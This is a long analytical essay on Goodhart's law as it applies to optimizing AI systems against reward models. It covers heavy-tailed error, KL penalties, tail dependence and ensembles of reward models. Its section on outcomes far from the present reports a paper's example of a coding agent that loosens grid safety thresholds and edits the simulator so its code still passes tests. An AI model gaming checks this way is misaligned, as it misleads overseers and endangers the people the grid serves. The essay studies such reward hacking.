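They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting β to hold the KL divergence near a target. In their toy model, a system can change three things: the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward model, and how large an error it exploits. With the KL divergence fixed, a system that exploits larger errors has to offset the added divergence by exploiting them less often or by giving up quality. Once the score is large, giving up quality lowers it very little, so the system gives up quality first. The argument is plausible, but they don't offer it as a proof.

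A language model with a limit on answer length can produce only finitely many answers, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The theorem matters in practice only if scores follow a heavy tail up to very large values, and the tested reward models seemed to have light tails.

With light tails, the penalty works as intended. Theorem 4 assumes that V and X are independent and light-tailed, that V has no upper limit and that U is continuous. As β shrinks to zero, the average goal of the best system grows without limit, because the weights increase exponentially with the goal, however much of the score is error. Here too the noise must be lighter than exponential, because with exponential noise of rate 1 the total weight becomes infinite once β falls to 1.

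Best-of-n seems less exposed to catastrophic Goodhart than training with a KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues show that for scores in their family, best-of-n raises the average score by at most on the order of (ln n)^(1/θ), and its divergence from the original system grows with the score. They conclude that it avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart and propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on a stricter measure of divergence.

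This limits how far the score can inflate but doesn't protect the goal. If the noise in the two-player example has the tail exp(−√x), which belongs to their family with θ = 1/2, the share of good players still falls from 0.73 at a threshold of 1 to 0.54 at a threshold of 10. The team would still end up with ordinary players, though without an absurdly high score.

### No gain is not the same as harm

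When the authors first presented the result online, one reader objected to the word "catastrophic", pointing out that ending up where you started isn't a catastrophe. He imagined an AI company reading the theorem as good news, because it seems to prove that optimization does no harm even in the worst case.

The authors replied that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for a model losing its ability at one task after training on another. Such a model doesn't do much worse than random on the first task. They also explained that their result stops at the baseline because they assumed independence in order to study the regressional effect, and under independence the goal can't fall below the baseline.

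They said that getting below the baseline requires assuming some dependence between error and goal. They considered the extremal effect more important overall, but they were not trying to model it.

The reader was right about the theorem, and the word does suggest more than the paper proved. But "no worse than the baseline" is reassuring only if the baseline is acceptable. According to the paper, a company whose alignment training leaves a system no better than the raw model has failed at what it set out to do, and for a very capable system, random behaviour might itself be destructive.

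The guarantee also fails if the error is not independent of the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* warns that if the goal is heavy-tailed, its average could go to minus infinity while the KL divergence stays small. When the error is independent, the goal's average has a lower bound, so this can't happen.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses "catastrophe" in a stronger sense, where optimizing the proxy is worse than ignoring it. Its main result is that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy will do worse than one that ignores it, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward.

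### A rise and fall is not enough evidence

Independent noise can make the goal rise with the proxy for a while and then fall. This pattern of overoptimization therefore doesn't establish the extremal effect, in which the search leaves the region where the proxy works.

Kwa and colleagues tested this by simulating best-of-n searches with n from 1 to 65,536. In most of them, the goal had a standard deviation of 2 and the error a standard deviation of 1, giving a correlation of about 0.89 between proxy and goal. With normal error, the goal kept rising with n. They also tried six combinations with heavy-tailed error, using lognormal distributions and Student's t, which resembles the normal distribution but has power-law tails. In five of them, the goal rose and then started to fall at an n of around 100 or 1,000, and in the sixth it peaked far later. With the Lévy distribution, whose tail is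 so heavy that its average is infinite, the goal never rose noticeably above the baseline. They ran only 100 trials at each setting, so the exact position of each peak is uncertain, but the pattern agrees with the theorems.

In these simulations, every candidate drew its error from the same distribution whatever its true value, so the relationship between goal and error did not change at high scores. In Garrabrant's circle, the goal also rises and then falls back to the baseline, but the relationship does change near the edge. Someone who saw only the two curves of average V against n could not tell which was which.

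## Does error that is independent in ordinary cases stay independent in extreme ones?

Error that is independent in ordinary cases may not stay independent in extreme ones, because independence is a property of a distribution of cases, and a search changes the distribution. A single player has one fixed ability and one fixed error, say V = 1 and X = 3, so it makes no sense to ask whether they are independent. Independence depends on how often each ability occurs together with each error across a population.

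Suppose ability V is either 0 or 1 and error X is either 0 or 3. If the four kinds of player are equally common, error is independent of ability. If instead 40 percent of players have V = 1 and X = 0, another 40 percent have V = 0 and X = 3, and the remaining two kinds make up 10 percent each, the correlation between ability and error is −0.6, although no player's ability or error has changed.

The proof that pure noise can't push the goal below the baseline requires independence across the whole reference distribution, including kinds of player too rare for the team to have met and checked.

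### One player in a million

Let ability V and error X be independent among ordinary players, each with a standard normal distribution. One player in a million instead has V = −10 and X = 20, perhaps because the condition that made him enormously tall also left him unable to run. His score is V + X = 10, and an ordinary player has less than one chance in a trillion of exceeding it.

Such players hardly affect the usual statistics, but one of them wins whenever any are among the candidates. They shift the covariance between ability and error by about 0.0002 (10 × 20 divided by a million) and lower the correlation between score and ability from 0.7071 to 0.7070.

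| Candidates (n) | Chance that a rare player is among them | Winner's average V | Winner's average V without rare players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | −5.1 | 3.4 |

The average goal peaks when n is about 14,000 and drops below the baseline when n is about 280,000. With ten million candidates, the team will almost certainly draft someone with an ability of −10.

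If the rare players, one in a million, instead had V = 10 and X = 0, they would also score 10, and searching ten million candidates would be an excellent idea. The data from ordinary players would look the same in both cases, so they aren't evidence for either.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Among 10,000 normally distributed scores, an average of 0.3 lie more than four standard deviations above the mean. The highest of a million such scores is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. A team that checks its errors on 10,000 players and then picks the top scorer from a million candidates will therefore probably have checked nobody with a score that high.

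A larger sample helps only slowly. The correlation in a sample of 10,000 varies by about 0.01 by chance, which is fifty times the shift that the rare players cause. The team might look for the rare players directly. If it finds none among 10,000, it can be 95 percent confident that they make up less than about 3 in 10,000 of the population. If they were that common, a search through another 10,000 candidates would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. To reduce that chance to 1 percent with the same confidence, the team would have to check about 300 times as many players as it plans to search.

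So anyone who claims that the error stays independent at extreme scores needs a reason beyond the data. For example, if the clerk who mistypes scores never sees the players, his mistakes can't depend on their ability, however extreme the scores. We have no comparable reason when we predict ability from height, because height itself affects how well people move.

### A proxy that is too simple

Garrabrant's general reason to expect trouble at high scores in particular is that "patterns tend to break at simple joints". He means that a pattern is more likely to fail on a set of cases that is simple to describe, such as the cases with very high scores. This is more a hunch than an argument, but several mechanisms fit it.

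Model insufficiency, as Manheim and Garrabrant call it, requires no change in the world. Someone fits a simple rule to a narrow range of cases, and the terms the rule omits are small within that range but large outside it.

For example, suppose that a player's ability depends only on his height s, measured in standard deviations from the average, and that V = s − 0.02s³. The cubic term stands for the cost of being very tall. A team that fits a straight line to a large sample of ordinary people gets U = 0.94s, and the error is

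X = U − V = 0.02(s³ − 3s).

The correlation between score and ability is about 0.999. The error is uncorrelated with the score, as always after a least-squares fit, but the score still determines it exactly. The error is 0.04 at two standard deviations, 1.0 at four and 6.4 at seven. Ability peaks at a height of about 4.1 standard deviations, which one person in 44,000 exceeds, and is below average past 7.1.

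Two rules for how metabolic rate depends on body mass are hard to tell apart over a narrow range of masses. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* describes how biologists once expected an animal's metabolic rate to rise with the 2/3 power of its mass, because animals lose heat through their surface. In the 1930s Max Kleiber found that the 3/4 power fitted better. If one animal is ten times heavier than another, the two rules' predictions of how much faster its metabolism runs differ by 21 percent, which individual variation could easily hide. For a mass ratio of a million, they differ by a factor of 3.2.

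### A change of regime

A team can also learn the right relationship for every case it has seen and still be wrong about extreme cases, because a different process generates them. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as V = U + x for scores up to some boundary a, and V = U + y for scores above it. The error is then −x up to the boundary and −y above it, so a team whose data all lie below a sees a constant error and cannot tell from the data that it will change.

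In one of their examples, a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so its readings no longer relate to wind damage as they did at lower speeds. In the other, the gauge works, but the relationship between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the part of the air that the ground directly affects.

In this simple model the harm is temporary. If x = 0, y = −5 and a = 4, the goal is about −1 at a score just above 4, but it then rises with the score and passes its earlier peak at a score of 9. A change of regime causes permanent harm only if the slope also changes, so that a higher score no longer brings more of the goal. Garrabrant's sugar example is closer to this case. Humans evolved to like sugar when it was scarce and went along with good nutrition, but people who can eat as much of it as they like become less healthy.

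### The edge of the possible

Garrabrant's circle, where score and ability have a correlation of 0.8 and no player lies more than 5 from the centre, can show how independence disappears. Multiplying every score by 1.25 doesn't change who wins, and without the circle it would make the error exactly independent of ability. The circle excludes so few players that the error is still almost independent of ability for ordinary ones.

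On the original scale, the most likely ability for a player who scores U is 0.8U until that line meets the circle, at a score of about 3.9 and an ability of 3.1. Beyond that point, the most likely ability lies on the circle, at √(25 − U²), and falls to 2.2 at a score of 4.5, 1.0 at 4.9 and 0 at 5. The average ability starts to fall at a slightly lower score, because abilities spread out around the line and the circle cuts off the highest ones first. Near the edge, the score almost determines the ability, and therefore also the error.

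It takes more than a hundred million random draws to expect a score above 4.5, and tens of trillions to expect one above 4.9, so a team that picks from existing players would never get far past the bend. But rarity doesn't limit a search that constructs its cases, as when an engineer adjusts a design step by step or a developer trains an AI system. The same applies to the cubic example, where ability falls below average only at heights that fewer than one person in a trillion would reach.

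### Competition for resources

The circle is an arbitrary boundary, but limits on time, money or attention have a similar effect. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people care about several attributes and the proxy measures only some of them. A resource limit forces trade-offs between the attributes.

Their example is a content recommender. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and V is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy U includes only revenue and engagement quality, because the other two are harder to measure.

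Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The goal is then 16 and the score is 2. As the system shifts attention towards the measured attributes, the goal rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. The score is only 10 at that point, so the optimization continues. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 and the other two at zero. The score and the goal are then both 14.1, which leaves the goal about two points lower than at the start.

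The measured and unmeasured attributes can vary independently while users have attention to spare, but once the system has used all of it, increasing one attribute requires reducing another.

Two theorems generalize the example. The first is that if the optimization settles on a final state, every unmeasured attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the system could lower one a little and use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute and its score. The second gives two conditions under which the goal's value ends up arbitrarily low. Every sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmeasured attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns can meet the first condition, because further gains in the measured attributes become worth less and less compared with what the system gives up for them.

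The model allows improvements that require no sacrifice, such as a better design or a settlement that spares both sides a war, if the world starts below the resource limit. Such a world can improve in every attribute at once. The objection that the model leaves no room for these improvements is true only at the limit.

The assumption that lowering any attribute always frees resources for the others is stronger. In practice some attributes support each other. If users leave a platform when its community turns nasty, damaging the community also reduces ad revenue, so a system that maximizes revenue has a reason to protect the community even though it doesn't measure it. The squared limit in the example also breaks the assumption. Pushing diversity below zero would use up attention instead of saving it, so the loss there stops at two points.

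Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that small increases in a proxy can advance the goal if the proxy contains the attributes people care about most in the current state, relative to the resources they require, and the system doesn't waste resources. As the state changes, people can replace the proxy before it stops working, provided the system changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up and lets them change its objective.

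### Outcomes far from the present

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* reaches a similar conclusion without a resource limit. It assumes that nearly all possible outcomes are much worse than the present one. Untrained behaviour rarely reaches these outcomes. A humanoid robot with random settings, for example, falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A very capable robot that maximizes an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective, probably producing one of the many bad outcomes.

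In the paper's practical example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Fewer outages normally mean a healthier grid. But most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then edits the simulator so its code still passes. This reduces outages but increases the risk of a major blackout.

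The main theorem puts a lower bound on how much information about the goal a proxy must contain to be safe under unlimited optimization. The bound is D/p, where p is the best chance a capable agent has, on average, of bringing about any one particular outcome, and D is a KL divergence that grows as the value of optimizing an arbitrary objective falls further below the safety threshold. If the safety threshold is 0.5, optimizing an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, a small data set of less than 300 kilobytes. The paper's conclusion that the requirement is astronomical therefore holds only if safe outcomes are far rarer, or single outcomes far harder to bring about, than in this example.

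The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is an extreme assumption, since it means we can learn nothing about unusual cases from ordinary ones. A second theorem relaxes it by grouping outcomes into clusters of equal value, but the value of one cluster still gives no information about the value of another.

### Equal correlations, different tails

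Correlation is a poor guide to extremes, so statisticians who study storms, floods and market crashes use a quantity called tail dependence. For score and ability, this is the probability that a player in the top fraction by score is also in the same top fraction by ability, in the limit as the fraction shrinks to zero.

If score and ability have a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, about 38 percent of the top 1 percent by score are also in the top 1 percent by ability. For the top one in a million, the overlap is about 10 percent, and in the limit it is zero. The limit is zero for every correlation below 1. With Student's t distribution, *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives

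λ = 2·P(T > √((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where ρ is the correlation, ν is the number of degrees of freedom (fewer means heavier tails) and T follows a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For a correlation of 0.8 and four degrees of freedom, λ is about 49 percent. Two populations with the same correlation can therefore differ completely in how often the best scorers are also the best players.

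Malevergne and Sornette point out in *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* that zero tail dependence is not the same as independence. In the Gaussian case, ability still rises with the score at every level, but the top scorers are very good players rather than the very best.

The same formula applies to goal and error. With zero correlation and four degrees of freedom, λ is still about 8 percent, compared with zero for independent variables. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* concludes that tail dependence and linear correlation have no general relation. A team could find no correlation between ability and error and still see extreme errors occur mainly among players of extreme ability.

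Such a link is harmful when large positive errors go with low ability. It does no harm in this t distribution if goal and error have the same spread, because they are then interchangeable and a player who scores u has an expected ability of u/2, exactly as with independent normal errors. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* also describes a distribution with one-sided dependence, in which extreme high values occur together but extreme low values do not.

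Malevergne and Sornette tested how well data can distinguish the two kinds of tail. They simulated 1,000 pairs of series from t distributions, with 1,250 observations per series (about five years of trading days), and checked whether their test detected that the dependence wasn't normal. It usually did with four degrees of freedom, but it could not do so reliably with 20. Even with 20, tail dependence is more than 10 percent at correlations above 0.7 or 0.8. They warn that someone who wrongly assumes normal dependence may miss as many as three in five joint extremes.

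In their real data on the German mark and the Swiss franc from 1994 to 1998, three of their four measures were consistent with normal dependence. The fourth, which is the most sensitive to the tails, strongly rejected it, and they suspected that a single outlier caused the rejection.

Engineers face the same choice when they design for storms. Kereszturi, Tawn and Jonathan, in *Assessing extremal dependence of North Sea storm severity*, distinguish two classes of joint tail behaviour that imply very different risks of one storm damaging several offshore structures. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, trace several common mistakes about correlation to the assumption that the convenient properties of normal and similar distributions hold for all distributions.

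### Do the regressional and extremal effects differ only in degree?

One might object that the extremal effect is just a large regressional effect, because in both cases selecting on an imperfect score yields less than the score indicated. The transition between the two is also gradual. If the radius of Garrabrant's circle grows from 5 to 50, no practical search reaches the bend, and what remains looks like ordinary regression.

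Independent heavy-tailed noise can make a proxy work well for a while before it fails, so the timing of the failure doesn't reliably separate the regressional effect from the extremal one. The popular distinction, that the regressional effect is there from the start and the extremal effect appears only later, is therefore wrong.

The objection is partly right. Someone who knew the whole joint distribution of U and V, including the rarest cases, could calculate the expected goal for every score and choose the score where it is highest. That one calculation would account for both the regressional and extremal effects. Robert Wadlow's height would not surprise this person, because the distribution would already include very tall people with pituitary disorders.

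The difference between the two effects matters for real teams because they learn the distribution from ordinary cases. In the one-in-a-million example, the correction for noise halves every score, which is right for almost everyone. But for a player who scores 10, it predicts an ability of 5 when his real ability is −10. Estimating the ordinary variances more carefully would not improve this prediction. The two effects therefore differ in whether what a team learns from ordinary cases still applies to the selected ones. Whether a failure is extremal depends on both the sample the team studied and the cases its search selects. The same player can be an extremal failure for a team that studied only people of average height and a predictable one for a team that studied giants.

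### Does the score always contain the goal?

Another objection is that in many failures the score at the extremes has nothing to do with the goal, whereas the equation U = V + X seems to imply that the goal is always part of the score and that the error only blurs it. For example, a count of smiling faces is a fair measure of human happiness in ordinary cases, but filling a warehouse with smiling dolls would raise the count without making anyone happier.

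The equation only defines the error X as the score U minus the goal V, so it holds for any score and goal on a common scale, however they are related. Suppose U and V are unrelated and have the same variance. The correlation between error and goal is then −0.71, since a higher goal with an unchanged score means a lower error. In this notation, a score unrelated to the goal therefore has an error that depends strongly on the goal.

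The objection does succeed against treating independence as a natural default. If the error is independent of the goal, the average score of players with ability v is v plus a constant. Two players whose abilities differ by ten points must then differ by ten points in average score, whether they are ordinary or extraordinary. This is a strong assumption about the proxy, and it fails as soon as the score stops responding to the goal. A judge who can't tell a very good answer from a brilliant one will give both the same mark, so the judge's error (the mark minus the true quality) is lower for the brilliant answer.

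Zero correlation between error and goal is a much weaker claim than independence. If the score and goal are positively correlated, multiplying the score by the right constant makes the error uncorrelated with the goal, as the factor of 1.25 does in the circle example. Finding no correlation may therefore show only that the team chose a scale for the score that removes it.

The additive form is most natural when some features raise the score without affecting the goal. For example, a confident tone may raise an answer's rating without improving the answer, and in ordinary answers tone and quality may vary separately. But if length is limited, adding persuasion may eventually require cutting substance.

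### Sorting failures by what someone got wrong

If the line between the effects depends on what the team knows, one could classify the failures by the team's mistake instead. The 2025 typology that Mateusz describes does this with a causal diagram, in which an intervention affects a target and the target affects a measurement. The diagram has three parts that a person can get wrong:

- The structure is the set of variables and the causal links between them.
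- The function is how strongly, and in what shape, one variable affects another.
- The randomness is the distribution of the chance influences on each variable.

The typology also classifies mistakes by when they arose. In a learning failure, the person's picture was wrong from the start. In a transfer failure, it was right, but the world has since changed. In a non-interference failure, it would have stayed right if the person's own action hadn't disturbed something outside the picture.

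In this scheme the extremal effect is a functional error, the causal effect is a structural one, and the adversarial effect is a change in the environment between learning and action. The cubic example fits the functional category well, since the team has the right variables but the wrong curve. Wrongly assuming that accidents have thin tails is a mistake about randomness, so the heavy-tailed noise of the previous section belongs to a different class from the extremal effect.

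Mateusz's explanation of the regressional effect is less convincing. In the diagram, an intervention cannot change the chance influences, so Mateusz attributes the effect to a direct link from the intervention to the measurement that bypasses the target. That fits a teacher who coaches pupils for one particular test, but not a team that drafts the tallest of a thousand strangers, since the team intervenes on nothing and only picks the person whose error was large.

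For something to be a Goodhart failure under the typology, the result must also show us that we should have acted differently. By that standard, a team that drafts on equally noisy scores and gets a disappointing player has not had a Goodhart failure, because it would draft the same player again.

The one-in-a-million example doesn't fit clearly into the scheme. One could say that the team misjudged the distribution of errors, which is a mistake about randomness, or that it missed a medical condition that affects both height and ability, which is a mistake about structure. Both descriptions fit the same data. To choose between them, the team would need to know why the rare player scores 10.

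## What happens when errors are linked to value, or to each other?

Correlated misestimation has two forms. The error in a player's score can depend on his ability, so that the scores overrate some kinds of player more than others. Or several scouts can make the same mistake about the same player, so that asking more scouts helps less than it would if their errors were independent. The theorems for independent error don't cover either form.

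### Four outcomes

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error X is independent of the goal V. They consider only the cases whose score U exceeds a threshold, and distinguish four possible outcomes as the threshold rises.

| Outcome | Correlation of score and goal among the selected | Average goal among the selected |
|---|---|---|
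| No Goodhart | stays positive | approaches its maximum |
| Benign | falls to zero | approaches its maximum |
| Weak | any | stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | any | falls to its minimum |

The definitions overlap. For example, with independent normal errors the correlation is positive at every threshold but shrinks towards zero, so the case counts as both "no Goodhart" and "benign". The meaning of "strong" has also changed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, which El-Mhamdi co-wrote, used it to mean a negative correlation among the top scores, which independent power-law noise could produce. The 2025 sense requires the goal to fall to its minimum, which independent noise can't cause because it never pushes the average goal below the baseline.

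### Normal distributions

Suppose V and X are jointly normal with averages of zero. Write a for the variance of V, b for the variance of X and c for their covariance, which is negative if better players tend to have lower errors. The score U = V + X then has variance a + b + 2c, and its covariance with V is a + c. For normal variables, the expected goal at a given score is the score times the ratio of these two numbers. At a high threshold u, most of the selected scores lie just above u, so

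E[V | U > u] ≈ u · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

When c = 0, this is the formula for independent noise. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that a link between goal and error changes the slope, but the outcome stays benign.

A negative link between the goal and the error can even help, by raising the slope, when the goal varies more than the error. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the slope is 0.67 when c = 0 and 0.78 when c = −0.3. Under a negative link, better players tend to have lower errors, so a player who reaches a high score anyway must be better still. If c is below −b, the winner is on average better than his score. When the error varies more than the goal, a negative link lowers the slope, and when the two variances are equal, the slope is one half whatever the covariance.

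The reassuring conclusion depends on the assumption that a is greater than b. The covariance c can't exceed √(ab) in absolute value, so under this assumption a + c is always positive, and so is the slope. Without that assumption, the slope can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so a harder search finds steadily worse players.

A team would notice this before searching, because the correlation between score and ability among ordinary players would then be −0.35. Jointly normal variables follow the same straight line throughout the distribution, so the slope at the extremes has the same sign as the ordinary correlation. A proxy can look good in ordinary data and reverse at high scores only if the dependence between goal and error changes with the score.

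### Accurate scores for the best players

In their abstract, Majka and El-Mhamdi state the result more broadly, saying that dependence between goal and error does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. Their proof covers only jointly normal variables, and Kwa and colleagues show in a footnote, with a counterexample, that the broader version is false.

In the counterexample, ability is standard normal. Players with ability between −1 and 1 are scored with a normal error of variance 4, and everyone else is scored exactly. At every level of ability, the error averages zero and has light tails. If the same error applied to everyone, the average ability of the selected players would rise without limit as selection became stricter.

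The footnote gives the limit of the average goal as 0, but direct calculation gives 1. A player outside the noisy group passes a high threshold t only if his ability is at least t, which has probability roughly exp(−t²/2). A player in the noisy group with ability v needs an error of at least t − v, which has probability roughly exp(−(t − v)²/8). This is far larger, so nearly all the selected players come from the noisy group. Expanding the square shows that, within that group, the chance of passing grows with ability like exp(tv/4). As t increases, the selected players are therefore increasingly those with the group's highest ability, which is 1, and the average approaches 1.

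| Threshold | Average V, error only for abilities from −1 to 1 | Average V, same error for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.0 |
| limit | 1 | no limit |

The correction doesn't affect the point of the example. Scoring the best players exactly made the outcome of strong selection much worse, because they could no longer benefit from lucky errors and ordinary players with lucky errors outscored them. Strong selection can therefore fail even when the error is unbiased and light-tailed at every level of ability. It can also do worse than the average player. If the noisy players were those with abilities between −2 and −1, the same calculation would give a limit of −1, below the average ability of 0.

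### A reversal that the correlation hides

Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case has a heavy-tailed error and leads to the strong outcome. Ability has an exponential distribution with an average of 1. For a player with ability v and error X, X^α equals 1 plus an exponential variable with an average of 1/v. Errors are therefore never below 1, and weak players can have very large ones. Over the whole population, the error follows a power law, P(X > x) = 1/x^α.

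With α = 3, the correlation between score and ability among all players is 0.65, which most teams would accept. The next table shows the average ability of the players above each threshold.

| Threshold | Share of players kept | Average ability |
|---|---|---|
| none | all | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1 in 85 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1 in 890 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 1 in 3,400 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 1 in 27,000 | 0.00004 |

As the score threshold rises, the high scorers are at first mostly very good players. But ability has a light tail, so above a score of about 10 almost everyone got there through a huge error. The players with huge errors are the weakest ones, so average ability ends far below the baseline. If ability and error were jointly normal with the same variances and covariance, expected ability would keep rising with score, by 0.61 per point. The two cases cannot be distinguished by any correlation computed from ordinary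 players.

In this example, the errors of weaker players are more spread out, and this pattern holds throughout the population. A team that knew the true abilities of a few thousand players could therefore see it by plotting their errors. The same plot would show nothing in the earlier example with one rare player in a million.

For a high threshold u, the average goal is about 1/u^α. A larger α means a lighter error tail and a faster fall in the goal as u rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi stress that this is the opposite of what happens with independent error. The contrast depends on measuring selection pressure by the threshold rather than by the share selected. The share of players who score above u is also about 1/u^α, so a team that keeps the top one in a million ends up with an average ability of about one millionth whether α is 2 or 3. With the lighter tail, the team reaches that point at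 a lower score.

### Equal averages and equal spreads

Even checking that the error has the same average and the same spread at every level of ability isn't enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves in its Theorem 6 that the error can average zero and have the same variance at every value of the goal, while the goal's average value among the selected cases goes to minus infinity.

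In this construction, ability is at most 0, and lower abilities are exponentially rarer. The error has a power-law tail, and only the thickness of that tail varies, with worse players having thicker tails. An error ten times as large is 10,000 times rarer for a player with an ability of 0, but only about 1,300 times rarer for one with an ability of −9. A small chance of a large negative error keeps each player's average error at zero. At a high enough threshold, the thicker tail outweighs the rarity of bad players, and as the threshold rises further, worse and worse players dominate the group above it.

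The decline is extremely slow. Among players whose scores are a million times the smallest positive error, the average ability is roughly −3.5, compared with a baseline of −1. Fewer than one player in a billion billion scores that high, so a search that draws candidates at random would not detect the decline. Still, the theorem establishes that the limit depends on how the error's tail changes with the goal, which averages and variances don't measure.

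The same paper includes a simulation in which the harm comes much sooner. An algorithm recommends a series of items to a user and adjusts each one according to whether the user asks for more or less of some quality. The user's taste is a mixture of a fixed preference and the items already seen. The goal is the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds. The proxy uses the same formula but gives the fixed preference ten times its true weight, so it underestimates how quickly the user forms habits.

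The simulation tried 100,000 versions of the algorithm, which differed in how strongly they reacted to the user. The proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score reached a goal value of 986, while the best available version reached 56,539. According to the paper, an example this simple isn't compelling evidence about real systems. But the error came from one wrong assumption about the user rather than from chance, and the search found the version that benefited most from that assumption.

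The two groups disagree about what a light-tailed score implies. Kwa and colleagues treat it as a strong sign that the error is light-tailed too. If goal and error were both heavy-tailed, their extremes would have to cancel to produce a light-tailed score, which they consider unlikely in practice. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* suggests, speculatively, that such cancellation may well happen. A test score may have a narrow range while the real consequences of a bad algorithm do not, so a disaster that the test can't register appears as a huge positive error. Selection doesn't favour such a case merely because its error is large, since its score is ordinary. Selection does damage only if disasters are more common among the high scorers.

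Gao and colleagues found that training against small reward models eventually reduces performance on the goal. Independent light-tailed error shouldn't have this effect, yet the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent of value, and that answers with a high error also contain features that make them worse. Other possible explanations they mention are that a stronger search might reveal heavy tails in the models they tested, or that the models Gao and colleagues used might have had heavy-tailed errors.

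### Errors that several judges share

A team that distrusts one scout can average the scores of several. Suppose each of k scouts makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two scouts have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by k². There are k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of rσ², so

Var(average error) = σ² · (r + (1 − r)/k).

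With r = 0.3 and ten scouts, the variance is 0.37σ². Adding scouts shrinks the second term but not the first, so the variance never falls below 0.3σ². Ten such scouts are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 2.7 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 1/r, or 3.3.

The table shows the effect on a best-of-1,000 search, with normal distributions and a variance of 1 for ability and for each scout's error.

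| Scouts | Winner's ability V |
|---|---|
| One | 2.3 |
| Ten, with r = 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Any number, with r = 0.3 | at most 2.8 |
| Ten independent | 3.1 |
| Perfect scores | 3.2 |

Averaging is worthwhile here, and it brings nearly all of its benefit within the first ten scouts.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies the formula, which is much older than AI, to panels of reward models and of language models that grade answers. It splits each judge's error into a part that all judges share and an individual part. Averaging reduces only the individual parts. Disagreement also reflects only those parts, because a shared error moves every score by the same amount. A panel can therefore agree closely and be badly wrong, or disagree a great deal and have an accurate average.

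They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Suppose all ten judges give two extra points to answers with a confident tone. Unbiased judges would give exactly the same scores if confidence really made an answer two points better. The team therefore needs outside evidence about quality to tell the two cases apart.

If the team measures the judges' errors against one stronger judge, that judge's mistakes enter every measured error and look like a shared error of the panel. Afrin and Shihab instead use two outside judges whose errors are independent. They compute the covariance between the two sets of measured errors, in which the outside judges' mistakes cancel. This worked in their simulations. In real data, the rankings of the two outside judges they tried had a correlation of 0.42 for answers to mathematics problems and −0.21 for answers to open-ended questions, so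 at least one of the two must have judged the open-ended answers poorly.

### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained groups of five reward models on the same data, starting from the same pretrained model, so the five differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and in the order of the data. A much larger reward model stood in for the goal and supplied the training comparisons. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25 percent of these comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters.

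"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" combined the scores of five reward models in three ways: the plain average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n searches of up to 12,500 answers, the plain average still led to overoptimization when the training data were noisy. The other two rules prevented this, and their final answers were up to about 75 percent better than those from single reward models. Under reinforcement learning, those two rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced quality.

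The lowest score protects against a bad answer unless all five models overrate it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for answers that all the models overrate. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

On ordinary data, the accuracy of the 25 reward models varied by only about a percentage point. But when one model picked the best of several answers, models from a different pretraining run rated its choice much lower than it did, while models from the same run still overrated it. Any two models from different runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Training a system against one reward model made the models disagree even more. Their similar accuracy on ordinary data was therefore a poor guide to how their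 errors would compare on selected answers.

Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run, and both worked better than single reward models. But some faults remained with every ensemble. Systems trained to write factually accurate summaries made them too short, those trained for general summary quality made them too long, and assistants overused stock formats. All the reward models in an ensemble rewarded these habits, so no way of combining their scores could penalize them.

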